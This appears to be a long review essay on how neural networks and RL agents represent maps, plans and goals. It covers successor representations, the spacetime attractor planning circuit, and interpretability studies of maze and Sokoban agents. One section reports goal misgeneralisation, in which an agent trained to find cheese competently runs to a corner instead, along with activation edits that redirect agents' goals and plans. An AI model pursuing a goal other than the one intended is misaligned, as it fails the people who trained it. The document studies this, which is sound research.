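A close match with brain recordings is no more reliable as evidence. The units in Sorscher and colleagues' network predicted the activity of cells in the entorhinal cortex of rats almost as well as another rat's cells did. But random maps with the same average activity and correlations between locations as the recorded cells did about as well. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that networks can succeed at such comparisons simply because their activity varies in many independent ways, which gives researchers more patterns to combine into a prediction.

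### Grids without a supplied place code

The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, the memory model discussed earlier, avoids part of this criticism because it isn't given a place code to copy. It learns by predicting its sensory input after each move, and it still develops periodic patterns. This answers the objection that researchers built the grid into the training target. It doesn't rule out that other design choices determine the grid's shape, because the penalty on activity affects whether the patterns become hexagonal.

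As an alternative, Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks to path integrate and also to spread the codes for different locations as widely as possible across the available activity patterns. Without being given any target activity to reproduce, the networks developed several groups of grid units with different spacings, as in the brain. This improves on the earlier networks, which developed only one spacing. But the rule for spreading out the codes is also a choice, which the researchers made because theoretical work had already shown that grid codes can represent many locations and resist errors. The results therefore show only that path integration can produce grids when combined with an efficient code.

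A network that learns from sensory prediction also may not have an SR. Predicting the next observation requires only the transition matrix T, which describes where one move will lead. The network might compute the long-run map M from T when it has to plan, or it might never compute M. Grid-like codes don't distinguish these cases, because T and M have the same eigenvectors. A better test would compare two locations that have the same immediate surroundings but lead to different places several steps later. If the network's activity at the two locations differs in the way M predicts, and the difference changes when the agent's habits change, the network is representing more than its next observation.

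None of these models has to choose a destination, so even a convincing one would be evidence only about maps. Evidence about goals requires a task in which the goal changes and the designers don't store its location for the network in advance.

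## Networks trained to plan, compared with the successor representation

In *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, Jensen, Doohan and colleagues (2026) gave networks maze tasks in which the rewards changed on every trial. In the main experiments, the networks saw the rewards only before setting off, so they had to remember either the goal or a plan for reaching it. The researchers also built a planning circuit by hand and compared it with the successor representation (SR). The circuit explicitly encodes the future and solves problems that an ordinary SR cannot.

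### The spacetime attractor

An attractor network's connections make its activity settle into one of a limited set of stable patterns. The fruit fly's sense of direction works this way. Cells for similar headings excite each other and cells for different headings inhibit each other, so the activity settles on a single heading even when the sensory evidence is noisy. Jensen and colleagues designed a circuit, the spacetime attractor, that settles on a whole path instead.

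Each unit in the circuit stands for one place at one step. For the corridor A–B–C–D and a plan three steps long, there are 16 units: four for the current step and four for each of the next three. The units for "B now" and "C after one step" excite each other because the agent can get from B to C in one move. "B now" and "D after one step" have no such connection. Units for different places at the same step inhibit each other because the agent can't be in two places at once. The connections between one step's units and the next step's therefore copy the corridor's layout.

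The agent's current location feeds into the units for the present, and the rewards feed into the units for the future. Each future unit receives only the reward available at its own place and step. When the network has settled, the activity r of the unit for place i after δ steps is proportional to

exp(βR(δ, i)) × Σ r(δ − 1, j) × Σ r(δ + 1, k)

where R is the reward, β sets how strongly rewards count, and the sums run over the places j and k that are one move from i. The activity for each step adds up to 1. Because the three terms multiply, a reward can't activate a unit unless the agent could have come from an active place and could go on to another.

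Suppose the agent starts in B and must step left or right each time. A gives a reward of 8 on step 1 only, and C gives a reward of 10 on step 3 only. The best plan is to go to A, back to B and on to C, for a total reward of 18. With β = 0.25, the activity settles at 0.87 for A at step 1, 0.89 for B at step 2 and 0.93 for C at step 3. The agent reads its next move from the units for step 1 and goes to A. The rest of the plan then moves forward by one step, so the units for step 1 now indicate B.

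When two routes are equally good, the circuit settles on one of them, and which one varies from run to run. It normally settles on the shorter of two unequal routes, but it can get stuck on the longer one if its activity starts close to that plan.

### What the SR loses by averaging

The researchers compared the circuit with an SR agent and a temporal-difference learner, which stores values, on four tasks in mazes on a four-by-four grid. They scored each model by how often it chose the best first move.

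| Task | Stored values | SR | Spacetime attractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal never moves | Solves it | Solves it | Solves it |
| The goal changes between trials | Fails | Solves it | Solves it |
| The goal moves during a trial | Fails | Fails | Solves it |
| Every place has a new random reward at every step | Fails | Fails | Solves it |

The SR agent had the exact successor matrix M for an agent that moves at random, and a list of each place's average reward over the trial. In the corridor example, those averages are 8/3 for A and 10/3 for C. With γ = 0.5, A is worth 3.67 and C is worth 4.39, so the agent goes to C, and from there it can earn at most 10.

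If the times are swapped, so that C gives a reward of 10 on step 1 and A gives 8 on step 3, the averages stay the same. The SR agent therefore goes to C again, which is now the correct move. Because the agent receives the same input for both schedules but they require opposite first moves, no choice of discount factor or policy could make it right both times. Keeping several SRs with different discount factors wouldn't help either, because the list of rewards doesn't include the times. The spacetime attractor receives different inputs for the two schedules, and on the second it settles on C, then B, then A.

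A successor representation could avoid the problem by treating each place at each step as a separate state. The reward list would then contain an 8 for "A at step 1" and a 10 for "C at step 3". For a random walker without discounting, going to A scores 13 and going to C scores 7.5. On the second schedule the scores are 4 and 12, so the agent makes the right first move on both schedules.

Jensen and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They expect such an SR to work well for a single moving goal, but they are less sure about the task with random rewards, where the best path may pass close to heavily penalized places that a random walker would often hit. The table would also be large, with 96 × 96 = 9,216 entries for 16 places and six steps. In the public reviews of *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, one reviewer concluded that the paper's main contribution is a representation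 and a circuit that uses it, more than a new planning algorithm, which seems right. The comparison rules out an SR over places, the kind neuroscientists usually propose, but it doesn't rule out the equation V = Mr.

An SR over places and steps would also be a kind of future code. But a spacetime attractor's activity represents the path the agent has chosen on this trial, so it changes when the rewards change, while an SR map for a random walker does not.

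### What the trained networks learned

A hand-built circuit can't show that a network would develop the same solution, so Jensen and colleagues trained five recurrent networks of 800 units on the random-reward task. At every step, training compared the network's next move with the best one. It also penalised strong activity and large weights, but it didn't require the network to report any later part of its path. The reward input was on during a planning period and off while the agent moved.

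At the end of planning, linear probes could decode where the agent would be at each future step. The researchers trained the probes with one current location held out at a time and tested them only on trials from that location, to avoid mistaking a cached policy for a plan. They also trained a probe to decode the agent's position two steps ahead from the network's activity at time 1. The same probe worked at other times in the trial, so the network had a code for "two steps from now" and not only for "at time 3".

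The weights were harder to interpret because trained units aren't labelled with what they represent. The researchers found the pattern of activity that best predicted each place at each step, and calculated how strongly the network's connections linked those patterns. The links between consecutive steps had an average correlation of 0.91 with the layout of the maze, compared with 0.72 for other mazes. The second figure is high because all the mazes were on the same grid, and squares that aren't next to each other are unconnected in every maze. The comparison left out the links between the present and the next step, where training on legal moves could have produced a match by itself.

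As the theory also predicted, the agent's location fed into the pattern for the present, and the reward at each future step fed into the pattern for that step. The trained networks also had weaker links between steps further apart, which the hand-built circuit lacked. These links reflected the places an agent could reach in two or more moves.

The researchers gave the network a choice between two routes of similar value. At the end of planning, they stimulated the pattern for being on one square of the worse route at step 2. Weak stimulation had no effect, but strong stimulation switched the whole plan to the worse route, including the steps they hadn't stimulated. When the stimulation stopped, the trained network returned to the better route, while the hand-built circuit could stay on the worse one.

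This is good evidence that the units for different steps constrain one another. It is not a test of the goal, because the stimulation changed the agent's planned route but not the square where the route started or the square it reached on step 4. The researchers also measured the effect on the plan that their probes recovered, not on the agent's moves.

The results do show where to look for a goal representation. During planning, the goal is in the reward input. Once that input is turned off, the network has to rely on what it has stored, and probes decode a path in which the destination is simply the agent's position at the last step. The network may hold no separate record of why the agent is going there.

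### Simpler tasks and simpler codes

The future code did not appear reliably in networks trained on easier tasks. Jensen and colleagues trained networks on a stationary or moving goal, with the reward input either always on or on only during planning. Of the four combinations, only a moving goal with reward input during planning alone produced a future code that carried over to new starting places. Even that network failed badly on the random-reward task. Networks trained on random rewards could also solve the easier tasks.

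The likely explanation is that the code requires more resources. Training rewarded small weights and low activity, and the networks trained on easier tasks had both. A code with separate patterns for every place and step also needs many units. Networks with fewer than about 300 units neither developed the code nor performed well on the random-reward task.

In the simpler networks, probes could decode whether the agent would visit a given square at some point in the trial, even where they couldn't recover a general code for when it would do so. An SR would contain the same information, since it records expected visits without arrival times. But a network that stored only the goal and the agent's location might also produce this result, because together they largely determine which squares the agent will cross. To identify an SR, researchers would need to find that the signal for a square weakens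 as the number of steps to it increases, and that part of the map stays the same when the goal changes.

The researchers also trained networks on mazes whose walls moved from trial to trial, with the wall positions as an input. Without any change to their weights, these networks did nearly as well as those trained in a single maze. They represented future moves, such as "from B to C, two steps from now", and the input for a wall suppressed the moves it blocked. Unlike an agent with an unpatched SR, such a network therefore adapts quickly to new routes as well as new rewards.

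### How much of the plan do the inputs supply?

The editors and reviewers at *eLife* rated the evidence in Jensen and colleagues' paper "compelling", but in the first round of reviews, one reviewer raised an objection that affects any search for goals. The reviewer argued that the reward inputs already specify future times and places, so most of the planning may be done before the network starts. The network might only be processing a sequence of actions that its inputs contain.

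In the published version, Jensen and colleagues limit their claim to planning with known rewards and leave open how an agent would work those rewards out. They suggest possible sources, including general knowledge (a chess player knows what checkmate looks like), instructions from someone else, and goal signals from the orbitofrontal cortex or hippocampus. A second attractor could also plan a route between regions and pass the next region down as a goal. In their analysis, the trained networks' choices followed long-run value more closely than immediate reward, and their mistakes came when the two best moves were close in value.

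The objection is stronger for some tasks than for others. With a moving goal, the input lists the goal's position at every step, so the network only has to find a point where it can intercept the goal. With random rewards, the input is a set of unrelated numbers that contains no path. In the corridor, for example, an agent in B can't reach D in time to collect a reward of 20 there on step 1. The reward input doesn't include that fact, so the network has to compute it from its representation of the layout.

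The reviewer has a point about goals, though. The experimenters decided what was worth pursuing and gave the networks that information already sorted by place and time. The networks developed their own code for the plan, but they didn't have to develop a goal, and neither did the grid agent, whose designers gave it a goal code.

Both reviewers also asked whether the circuit is really an attractor network, since its plans might depend on a constant input. The hand-built circuit's plans do depend on one, and if the rewards disappear, its activity spreads out again around the agent's current location. The trained networks kept enough of the plan to act on after their reward input was turned off, but only for the six moves of a trial.

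The second reviewer thought the short planning horizon was perhaps the most important limitation. In a ten-by-ten maze without noise, the hand-built circuit reliably planned 15-move routes when given the earliest step at which it could reach the goal. A two-level version planned a 40-move route by first choosing a sequence of regions. When the circuit fails on long routes, its plan usually jumps straight from the start to the goal.

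### A dispute about the algorithm

Dileep George argues in *Why belief propagation might be a better framework for planning in the prefrontal cortex* (2026) that the spacetime attractor is a flawed version of belief propagation, an older method that calculates probabilities by passing messages between linked variables. Belief propagation gives exact answers on a chain of time steps because the forward message to each step reflects only earlier steps and the backward message reflects only later ones.

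The spacetime attractor doesn't keep these messages separate. Each unit responds to the total activity of its neighbours, which already includes their response to that same unit. In the corridor, if each path's probability is proportional to exp(β × its total reward), the exact probability of being at A on step 1 of the first schedule is 0.79, but the attractor settles at 0.87. Once A is ahead, the unit for D at step 2 becomes inactive because only C leads to D, and this inactivity then counts as further evidence for A.

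Jensen and colleagues chose this approximation because the exact method would need three groups of neurons for every step, one for each of the two kinds of message and one for their product. George replies that belief propagation could use almost the same circuit, and that any brain recordings that support the attractor support belief propagation equally. He also argues that the attractor scales poorly and looks better than its rivals partly because the comparison put them at a disadvantage. He is right about the disadvantage in the case of the SR, which received only time-averaged rewards.

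The choice of algorithm affects where a goal representation might be found. In belief propagation, the backward messages depend on later rewards and the layout, but not on where the agent starts. In the first schedule, the message reaching step 1 is 13.2 for A and 25.4 for C, wherever the agent starts. A network that kept these messages in separate units would therefore have a signal that changes with the goal but not with the agent's starting position. In the spacetime attractor, the same units carry information about both, so changing the start changes their activity even when the goal is the same.

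### A path planner built on the SR

An attractor network can also plan with an SR. *Attractor Network Dynamics Enable Preplay and Rapid Path Planning in Maze-like Environments* (Corneil and Gerstner, 2015) describes one in which each place has a set of coordinates derived from the eigenvectors of M. For an agent that wanders at random, these coordinates can be scaled so that the dot product of two places' coordinates equals the expected discounted number of visits to one place when starting from the other. If one place is the goal and holds a reward of 1, this number is also the value of the other place.

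On the ring of eight squares, with γ = 0.5, the square opposite the goal scores 0.012. The scores rise to 0.024, 0.083 and 0.31 as the agent approaches the goal, and reach 1.15 at the goal itself. An agent that always moves to a higher-scoring square will reach the goal.

Corneil and Gerstner's network holds a single bump of activity at the agent's location. A weak input representing the goal then pulls the bump toward locations of higher value. In networks with large place fields, the bump moves smoothly around walls to the goal. Because the network already contains the map, it can do this for a new goal without further learning.

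In Corneil and Gerstner's network, the goal input marks a location in SR coordinates, and with one reward entry per place, it is also a set of reward weights. The network activates the places along the path one after another, whereas a spacetime attractor represents all the steps at once. A probe applied at a single moment would find the whole path in Jensen and colleagues' networks, but only one point of it in Corneil and Gerstner's. Corneil and Gerstner's goal input also doesn't specify when to arrive, so it would not help with a goal that appears in different places at different times.

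### Maps learned from memory and prediction

Networks can also plan in mazes they have never seen. In *From Memories to Maps* (2025), Fang and Rajan trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on many planning tasks inspired by rodent experiments. The transformer learned each new environment in context, using a record of its earlier experience while its weights stayed fixed.

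Fang and Rajan found that the transformer stored the results of intermediate calculations alongside its memories of particular experiences, and retrieved them when choosing an action. Neither standard model-free learning nor standard model-based planning explained how it chose. An experimenter who searched only the network's activity at the moment of choice could miss the earlier calculations.

This is compatible with an SR, which is also an intermediate result an agent can store before choosing. But ruling out the two classic strategies is not evidence for the SR, because a network could store many other things, such as the distance between two places or the first move of a route. To count as an SR, the stored results would have to predict discounted visits, even after the reward moved.

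Training a network to predict makes it more likely to form a predictive map. In their 2023 paper *Predictive Auxiliary Objectives in Deep RL Mimic Learning in the Brain*, Fang and Stachenfeld added a prediction task to the training of agents that learned from reward. The added task improved and stabilized learning, particularly in small networks, and in some settings predicting further ahead produced representations that transferred better to new tasks. They compared the part of the agent that made predictions to the hippocampus and the part that learned values to the striatum. This division resembles the one in SR theory, but they built the two parts separately. The study is therefore better evidence that predictive maps are useful than that a network will separate them from values by itself.

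Some agents seem to plan without being trained to predict. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (also from 2025), studied recurrent agents in ForageWorld, a large simulated environment with predators and patches of food that run out. The agents learned by model-free methods, yet they behaved as if they were planning, and their activity contained information about where they would be later. That information alone doesn't identify a plan, because if an animal always walks the same circuit, a probe could predict its later positions from its current position and heading. Jensen and colleagues' networks provide stronger evidence of planning because the rewards changed on every trial, and the best path changed with them.

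### Which tasks favour which kind of goal

If the goal never changes, stored values are enough, and a network under pressure to use few resources gains little from representing the goal separately. If the goal changes between trials but not within them, the network needs some record of it, and either a location marker or reward weights combined with an SR is enough. An explicit future code becomes useful when the best location depends on the time. Judging by the networks trained on a moving goal, having to remember the plan after the rewards disappear also seems to encourage such a code.

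None of these experiments can separate reward weights from a location marker, because none changed which outcomes the agent valued. No one showed that the networks trained on stationary goals used an SR, either. An SR could solve their task, but other methods could too.

A network's current task is also an unreliable guide to its code. The networks trained on random rewards could also reach a stationary goal, presumably using the mechanism they had learned for the harder task. An experimenter deciding where to look should therefore find out the hardest kind of goal the network was trained on.

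## Game-playing agents whose goals were found and edited

Jensen and colleagues gave their networks a list of rewards already sorted by place and time, whereas the agents in this section saw only a maze or a puzzle board and had to learn from experience what was worth pursuing. Three teams searched these agents for goals and plans without using SR theory, so their results are a fair test of what the theory would have added.

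### A mouse that runs past the cheese

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When they put it somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the corner. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent but pursues something other than what training rewarded.

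The same thing happened in a platform game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. The agent ran to the end and mostly ignored coins placed elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In the mazes, Langosco and colleagues also let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, and the agent's preference for the corner persisted until that region was quite large.

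*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined the internals of one of these agents. During its training, the cheese appeared at random within the top-right five-by-five squares. The agent is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image. Its intermediate activity is arranged in channels, each a grid laid over the maze. It has no memory, so every move depends only on the current image.

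The researchers studied more than 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at a junction. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances predicted its choice 82.4% of the time: from the cheese to the corner in a straight line, from the junction to the cheese in steps, and from the junction to the cheese in a straight line. The last is odd, because an agent that computed values from its routes, as an SR agent does, would not need straight-line distance through walls. But the evidence is weak, since removing that measure lowered accuracy only to 81.7%. Removing the distance from the cheese to the corner lowered it to 75.9%.

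### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 activations in all. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels by eye with the cheese in different places and found 11 that were active at the cheese's position.

To test these channels, they replaced the channels' activity in one maze with activity recorded in another. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, even if the walls differ. When the cheese is in different places, the agent should act as if the cheese had moved. Across 200 mazes, the agent's preferred action at the junction changed in 40% of cases when the cheese positions differed and in 11% when they matched. The 40% would have been below 100% even if the channels encoded the cheese's position perfectly,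 because the best move is often the same for two different positions. The 11% is more informative because it means that the channels also carry something besides the cheese's position.

A broader measure gave a weaker result. Across all open squares in 30 mazes, the swap changed action probabilities by an average of 1.26% when the second maze's cheese was in a random place and 0.88% when it was in the same place as in the first. Swapping 11 other randomly chosen channels changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively. Mini and colleagues concede that the gap is smaller than their hypothesis suggests, though an average over all squares can hide large changes at a few important junctions.

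In one experiment, the researchers left the cheese where it was and changed a single activation, setting it to +5.5 in one of the 11 channels at the position corresponding to a square they chose. The agent often, but not always, went to that square and ignored the cheese. Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were the hardest to make it visit.

### What the edits missed

The mazes contain no loops, so exactly one direct route connects any two squares. Mini and colleagues scored each edit by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct move at each step of that route, which allows a fair comparison of long and short routes. They removed the cheese, edited the channels to target each open square in turn, and averaged the scores across all the open squares of 13-by-13 mazes. The average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

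An agent that makes the correct move with probability 0.695 at every step is about twice as likely to complete ten steps without an error as one with probability 0.647 (2.6% versus 1.3%).

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. The network gets information about the cheese only from the image. If the 11 channels carried all the cheese information that the later layers use, writing a position into them should redirect the agent as well as moving the cheese does. The edits' weaker effect suggests that other circuits also carry the cheese's position.

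Another possible reason is that a hand-made edit is a poor copy of the activity that real cheese produces. Editing several channels worked better than editing one, even when the single edit was made much stronger, which rules out one version of this objection. Recording all 11 channels with cheese on the target square, then copying that activity into the same maze without cheese, would test the rest. If the agent still did worse than with real cheese, the missing information would have to be outside the 11 channels.

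The channels encode where the cheese is, rather than that cheese is worth having. In another experiment, Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activity in a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference while the agent was running. The agent then usually behaved as if the cheese were hidden. The same subtraction worked in a different maze only if the cheese there was within about two squares of its original position. If the subtraction had lowered a reward weight for cheese, the agent should have lost interest in cheese anywhere, so the researchers had evidently removed a location marker.

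SR theory gives a reason why a marker was found for the cheese's position but no weight for its reward. The position changed from maze to maze, so the network's activity had to represent it, but the reward never changed, so the network could store that in its connections.

### A puzzle agent that predicts its own moves

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets but cannot pull the boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that learned the game from reward alone, with no model of how the game works. Its network has three layers with memory and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels laid over the eight-by-eight board. After training, the agent solved 97.3% of new puzzles of the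 kind it had trained on.

The researchers guessed that such a network would plan square by square. They trained probes to read two things about each square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, or "never"
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, or "never"

In the four-square corridor, with a box on B and a target at D, the second answer would be "right" for B and C and "never" for A and D. These answers depend on what the agent does later, so a probe can get them right only by predicting the agent's behaviour.

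Most squares are "never", so plain accuracy is misleading. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The table shows this score averaged over the five possible answers, for probes on the middle layer and for baseline probes given only the board.

| What the probe predicts | Squares it reads | Network's activity | Raw board |
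|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next step onto the square | One | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Agent's next step onto the square | Three by three | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Next push of a box off the square | One | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Next push of a box off the square | Three by three | 0.95 | 0.52 |

The low scores of the probes on the raw board mean that the probes on the network's activity weren't computing the plan themselves. A wider view also helped the raw-board probes much more than the probes on the network's activity, so the network seems to store each prediction at the position of the square it concerns.

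Bush and colleagues also tried probes that predicted only whether the agent would visit a square again, which is a yes-or-no version of a row of the successor matrix M. These did slightly better than probes that also had to predict a direction. Probes for the agent's action one to ten steps ahead did poorly, scoring only a little higher than probes on the raw board even though they read the whole grid. The network represents what will happen at each place but, unlike Jensen and colleagues' networks, has no simple code for what will happen at each step. The difference may come from the tasks. Targets in Sokoban never move, so a planner needs the order of its pushes but not their exact timing.

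### Plans that grow from both ends

Bush and colleagues decoded the plan after each pass through the network to see how it formed. Arrows spread forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often in several places at once, until they met. When the plan sent two boxes to the same target, it usually changed in later passes to send one of them to another target. Plans formed even when the researchers removed the agent from the board.

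The plans also improved when the researchers made the agent wait before moving. They designed levels in which the obvious first push seals off a corridor with another box and target at its far end. The agent solved at least half of these levels without waiting when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three extra steps to do so when it was 14 squares long. This is evidence against a ready-made SR, which gives the expected visits to a distant square as quickly as those to a near one, whereas a network that builds its predictions square by square needs more time for longer routes.

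*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applied the agent-move probes to four other recurrent Sokoban networks, with between one and eight layers, and reported a similar trade-off between them. The shallower networks appeared to do less planning before each move and catch up over the next few moves. A researcher who probed such a network only at the start of a puzzle could miss much of its plan.

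Bush and colleagues also ran an informal version of the revaluation test for routes. When they added a wall across a planned route, the agent formed a new plan over the next few steps. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the agent used it in three of their five examples and kept to the longer route in the other two. An SR that updates only as the agent walks would have failed the added-wall test. The examples were selected, so they don't measure how often the agent succeeds.

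To find out whether the agent uses its plan, the researchers built 400 levels that each offered a short and a long route. In 200 of them the agent had to walk the route, and in the other 200 it had to push a box along it. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random patterns of similar size.

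| Layer edited | Agent's route | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| Second | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| Third | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The edits clearly changed behaviour over many steps, so they must have altered more than a signal for the next action. But the boxes still ended up on the targets. The researchers had found and changed the agent's plan, as Jensen and colleagues did with their maze networks, without changing its goal.

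### The circuits that extend a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in another agent of the same design. They labelled its 96 channels by hand and found that probes were unnecessary, because individual channels already represented directions. A "box right" channel, for example, is active at the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right.

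They called 59 of the channels path channels. Erasing what these had stored from the previous step cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Part of that difference comes from there being more path channels, but doing the same to a random 37 of them still cut the share solved by 41.3%.

The connections between path channels extend a plan by one square at a time. In a simplified version of the corridor, with a box at A and a target at D, the input first marks "push right" at A and at C, next to the target. The connections then spread the mark from both sides to B, which completes the plan. Connections that continue in a straight line are stronger than those that turn, so the plan extends along straight routes first. Squares with obstacles receive negative activity, which spreads back along the failed route and allows another route to form. If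 two directions compete for the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the backtracking by making the negative activity at obstacles positive. This preserved routes that would otherwise have faded in 85.1% of cases in channels for distant moves and 48.9% in channels for imminent ones. They found the same kinds of channels and connections in four more networks trained from different random starting points.

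The network's connections encode the effect of a single move, while its long-range predictions exist only as temporary activity. A search would look like this in the SR variant that Russek and colleagues described, which stores one-step transitions and computes M when it has to choose. An agent playing Sokoban practically needs this arrangement, because every puzzle has different walls and it can't keep one permanent map.

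But the activity doesn't behave like discounted expected visits. Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network a choice between routes of 7 and 13 squares and filled in all but two squares of each in advance. The agent took the longer route, whereas an SR would have favoured the shorter one because it discounts later reward. The network normally picks short routes because their two ends meet sooner, and filling in the squares removed that advantage.

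The timing information doesn't fit an SR either. Some path channels are best at predicting moves within the next 10 steps, and others at predicting moves 10 to 50 steps away. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over. Two SRs with different discount factors could also separate near moves from distant ones, but both would give more weight to a visit on the next step than to one 50 steps away. All five networks had channels that predicted moves 50 steps ahead better than the next move.

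The best candidates for a goal representation are eight channels that mainly mark the targets and help stop a plan from running past its destination. Nobody seems to have tested them by moving the marks. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the agent's next action in up to 99.7% of cases, but they edited the channels for its moves, not its targets. Their erasure test doesn't show whether the target channels represent the goal, because the targets stay visible in the image and the network can mark them again.

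A suitable test would be to erase the mark on one target, write it on an empty square, and see whether the agent pushes a box there from several starting positions. The image also starts backward plans at the targets without going through these eight channels, so the experimenter would have to change that signal as well, or the network would receive two conflicting goals.

### The agents and the four hypotheses

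| How the agent holds its goal | Maze agent | Sokoban agent |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward weights | Untested, since cheese was always worth the same | Untested, since targets were always worth the same |
| Location marker | Good evidence for the cheese, though the marker is incomplete | Channels mark the targets, but nobody has moved the marks |
| Explicit future code | Nobody looked for one | Future events at each square, with rough timing but no separate code for each step |
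| Cached value or policy | A possible source of the pull towards the corner | Unlikely to be the main mechanism, since the agent builds and revises plans |

Successor-representation theory would have given Mini and colleagues a second thing to look for, a map of expected visits that stays the same when the cheese moves, though it would not have identified which layer or channels to inspect. A failed edit is hard to interpret without knowing whether the network has such a map. The agent may have received the new goal correctly and still failed to reach it because the map gives too little weight to routes the agent seldom took in training.

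The standard theory would have been only partly helpful for studying the Sokoban agent. It correctly suggests looking for predictions about individual squares without exact arrival times. But the agent's predictions are its plan, and it rebuilds them whenever the targets or walls change, whereas the theory would have led researchers to expect stable predictions that a separate goal signal converts into values.

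### The pull towards the corner

The maze agent heads for the top-right corner even when there is no cheese. One possible reason is that it learned a map while running to that corner. Such a map would still reflect the old goal by predicting visits to the corner from almost everywhere.

However, a biased map isn't enough by itself. The mazes have no loops, so any route to the cheese from the corner's side of a junction must go back through the junction and into the cheese's branch, which takes at least two extra steps. With γ = 0.5, the expected visits to the cheese are therefore at least four times as high from the first square of the cheese's branch as from the first square of the corner's branch, whatever the agent's habits. An SR agent that valued only cheese would turn towards it at every junction, unless its map showed no chance of reaching it. With no cheese in the maze, every square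 would be worth zero and the agent would have no reason to prefer the corner.

The explanation works if the reward weights also give the corner itself some worth, which the agent might have learned because reward always came from that area. The biased map then magnifies this small error. Take five squares in a row: the cheese, L, J, R and the corner. An agent at J must choose between L and R. Suppose its map comes from runs in which it moved towards the corner with probability 0.9 at each of the three middle squares, and a run ended at either end. With γ = 0.5, the expected visits are:

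| Starting in | Visits to the cheese | Visits to the corner |
|---|---|---|
| L | 0.051 | 0.095 |
| R | 0.0001 | 0.461 |

Under the biased map, if the cheese is worth 10 and the corner 2, L scores 0.70 and R scores 0.92, so the agent turns away from the cheese. Under a map learned by moving at random, L would score 2.71 and R 0.71, so the agent would go to the cheese. With the cheese still worth 10, the agent heads for the corner once the corner is worth about 1.4 under the biased map, but the corner would have to be worth more than 10 under the random one.

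A cached policy is a simpler explanation. Training may have given the network a general tendency to move up and to the right, and another to move towards nearby cheese. The first tendency would operate with or without cheese, and the agent would need neither a map nor a stored value for the corner.

Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks a priority for reaching the top-right corner, which would make the corner a second goal. They recorded the network's activity in a maze with an added path to the extreme top right, subtracted its activity in the original maze, and added the difference to its activity during a run. This drew the agent more strongly to the corner. But subtracting the same pattern didn't weaken the attraction, although it should have if the pattern simply measured the corner's priority.

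The existing results fit both the SR explanation and a cached policy. Mini and colleagues found that their edits were less successful the further the target was from the usual route to the corner. The SR explanation predicts this because a biased map would assign few expected visits to squares far from that route. A cached policy predicts it too, because the agent would have to take more steps against its usual tendency. The SR explanation is an inference from the theory, and no one appears to have tested it.

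A revaluation test could show whether the agent computes values from an SR or relies on a cached policy. The experimenter would repeatedly start the agent one step from the corner and penalise it for entering until it stopped, without ever letting it walk there from further away. The experimenter would then place it at distant junctions in mazes without cheese and measure how much its probability of moving towards the corner had changed. If the agent uses an SR, its tendency to head for the corner should disappear at distant junctions as soon as the corner's reward weight has changed. If it uses a cached policy, the tendency should weaken near the corner but persist elsewhere.

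The experiment should measure the agent's actions as well as its value estimates. Langosco and colleagues found that in the coin game, the part of the agent that estimated value had learned a preference for a location, but the part that chose actions had not.

A convolutional network uses the same connections at every position, so retraining it to avoid the corner might weaken a general tendency to go up and right. That could look like the result expected from an SR. Training two comparison agents in the same mazes, one with built-in successor features and one with an ordinary policy, would show how large this side effect is. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a rebuilt version of the cheese task that would suit the experiment, because researchers can set how often the cheese appears in one corner and how often at random. They could therefore train agents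 with stronger and weaker habits.

A rapid change at distant junctions would rule out a purely cached policy, but it would not distinguish the SR from an agent that marks the corner as a goal and searches the maze afresh. To support the SR, a probe would have to show that immediately after the corner lost its value, the network still predicted more visits to squares on the old route than to equally distant squares off it.

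## Goals and predictive maps in language models

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The long-run map M could help with this, even though the task seems to require only one-step predictions like those in the transition matrix T. Topics persist in text, so a page that mentions a surgeon will probably go on to mention patients and nurses, and a model that already represents those expectations has less to work out at each later word. An SR-like code would also give similar representations to words with similar futures, which was Dayan's reason for proposing the SR. Transformers can also learn in the way an SR requires. In *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on reinforcement-learning problems, and the networks learned to carry out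 temporal-difference learning while reading a prompt, with their weights fixed.

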